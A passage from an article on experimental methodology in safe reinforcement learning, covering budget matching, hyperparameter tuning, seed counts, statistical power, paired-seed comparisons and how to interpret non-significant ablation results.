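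The comparison also depends on the difficulty of the task. In one *HASARD* task, the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones. PPOPID, a multiplier method designed to reduce overshooting, earned 75% of PPO's return on the easiest level and 25% on the hardest, at a cost of about 5 on both. PPO-Lagrangian came within 5% of PPOPID's return at a similar cost on the easiest level, but on the hardest it earned 8.0 at a cost of 9.7, while PPOPID earned 13.5 at 5.1. Testing only the easiest level would have missed most of PPOPID's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian.

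### Equal budgets of what?

Researchers can give two methods the same number of environment steps, gradient updates or tuning trials, or the same computing time, but they can rarely match all four at once. A sampling change usually alters at least one of these, so the choice of which to match affects how much credit the change gets.

Comparing methods at equal steps favours replaying old data, while comparing them at equal computing time favours collecting new data. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and SAC for 500 million steps each on a task with a robot arm. PPO used each step 6 times, and SAC, which replays old data, used each about 16 times. SAC took 41 minutes and PPO took 13, so PPO could have taken about 1.5 billion steps in the time SAC needed.

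ESPO used fewer samples than its baselines to make the same number of updates, so it could have made more updates with an equal number of samples. A new safety mechanism can also use more computation. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the new method's training time was 28.6 seconds, compared with 10 to 11 seconds for the baselines.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy tested a change in sampling while keeping the safety mechanism and the number of training steps the same. One PPOPID agent trained for 300 million steps on the hardest level, and another trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn. On the hardest level of the health-item task, the second agent had a return of 18.8 at a cost of 4.9, while the first had a return of 6.7 at a cost of 3.9. The higher cost may explain a little of this gain. In a shooting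 task, where the costs were nearly equal, training on easier levels first still raised the return by a third.

Tuning can matter more than any of these. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO's clip setting. On the easiest Goal task in *CRAX*, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return to 37.2 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, reached 36.8 in the same set of experiments, so it no longer had its earlier lead. On the pushing task, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81, while FOCOPS reached at most 71 in any of the tuning experiments.

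Tomilin and colleagues tuned five of their seven safe methods this way, leaving out the fixed penalty and CRPO. Their main results still use the original settings, which came from unconstrained walking tasks. They tuned only on the easiest levels and did not tune plain PPO, so tuning could also explain part of FOCOPS's 43-point lead over PPO on the middle level of the Goal task.

### How many seeds does an effect need?

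Suppose every cell of a four-cell experiment has n seeds, and results within a cell have standard deviation σ. The average of a cell then has variance σ²/n. An effect is the difference between two independent averages, and an interaction combines four, so their standard errors are

SE(effect) = σ√(2/n)  and  SE(interaction) = 2σ/√n.

With σ = 3 and n = 10, these are 1.34 and 1.90. In the invented example used throughout, the mechanism alone added 1 point, the sampling alone added 5, and the interaction was 2. The 95% confidence intervals, which would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, are roughly:

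| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism alone | 1 | −1.7 to 3.7 |
| Sampling alone | 5 | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| Interaction | 2 | −1.8 to 5.8 |

Only the sampling effect is clearly different from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

seeds. That is 6 for the sampling effect and 142 for the mechanism. An interaction needs twice as many seeds as an effect of the same size, so the 2-point interaction needs 71 per cell, or 284 training runs. An interaction half the size of an effect needs eight times as many seeds.

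*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning for language models, where results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per version, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99. With three seeds, as in many of the experiments described earlier, a gain would have to be about 11 points to be detected.

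Results vary much more between seeds on some control tasks than on others. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the average. This distance was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. They used ten seeds for most of their main results.

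Small samples can also make results look more precise than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. In the pushing task, FOCOPS averaged 64.3 over ten seeds in the main results and 52.8 over three seeds in a tuning experiment with the same settings.

More test episodes can't replace more training runs, because they measure the same trained agent more precisely without showing how another run would turn out. The average cost across seeds can also be within the limit when some agents exceed it, just as one agent's average can be within the limit when some of its episodes exceed it. Reporting the share of seeds within the limit would show whether this has happened.

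### Using the same seeds for every method

An experimenter can often reduce the noise by running every version with the same seeds and comparing results within each seed. If the paired results have correlation ρ and equal standard deviations, the standard error of an effect becomes

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.9, the earlier figure of 1.34 falls to 0.42. The experimenter calculates an interaction for each seed and averages the results.

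Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learned a tax policy with or without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018.

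Pairing runs by seed may help less on robot tasks. Two runs with the same seed can soon diverge if a sampling change makes one of them start more episodes and draw different random layouts. If the paired results are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't make the estimated difference between methods more precise, and if they are negatively correlated, it makes the estimate noisier. Separate random number streams for the network's starting weights and the environment would at least keep the starting weights the same.

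*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good model. It ran every version on the same 50 seeds and averaged the 50 per-seed differences. It calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing 50 seeds at random from the original 50 with replacement and recalculating the average. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate how much the paired differences vary, then choosing the final number of seeds based on the smallest improvement that would matter.

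### When an ablation finds no significant effect

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the rewritten algorithms in stages of increasing length. The paper isn't about safety, but it reports its ablation with unusual candor. The ablation compares full and reduced versions of the search on eight combinations of task and algorithm, with three search runs for each version. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

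| Version | Average score | p-value against the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.731 | – |
| Always rewrites the whole program | 0.687 | 0.383 |
| No initial phase of changing one part at a time | 0.704 | 0.250 |
| Short tests only | 0.687 | 0.195 |
| Medium tests only | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Long tests only | 0.700 | 0.383 |

The full method has the highest average, but none of the differences is significant. Li and colleagues say that eight pairs give "little power against effects of the observed size". They add that the last three versions each change three things at once, so the results can't isolate the value of testing in stages. They also note that in a separate comparison with three runs per version, the smallest possible p-value was 0.125, so even a very large effect could not have been significant.

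Li and colleagues are equally open about their largest gains. On one robot-arm task, the average return rose from 7 to 965, but the three seeds scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. They describe this as finding a solution that "sometimes trains". Their published returns also allow a rough check on pairing runs by seed. In 13 of the 24 comparisons without ties, the same seed gave both the original and the new algorithm their best result, compared with the 8 expected by chance. This suggests some correlation between paired runs, but probably much less than in Sharma's economy.

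A non-significant ablation doesn't show that a component is useless. In the invented example, the interval for the mechanism's effect includes zero, but it also includes 3.7 points, more than a third of the baseline's return of 10. The ablation also doesn't show that the sampling matters more than the mechanism, even if the sampling effect is significant. Supporting that claim requires an interval for the difference between the two effects.

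To show that a component adds almost nothing, the experimenter should decide in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, then run enough seeds for the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. If effects under 2 points don't matter and σ is 3, this takes about 18 seeds per cell if the estimated effect is exactly zero, and more otherwise.
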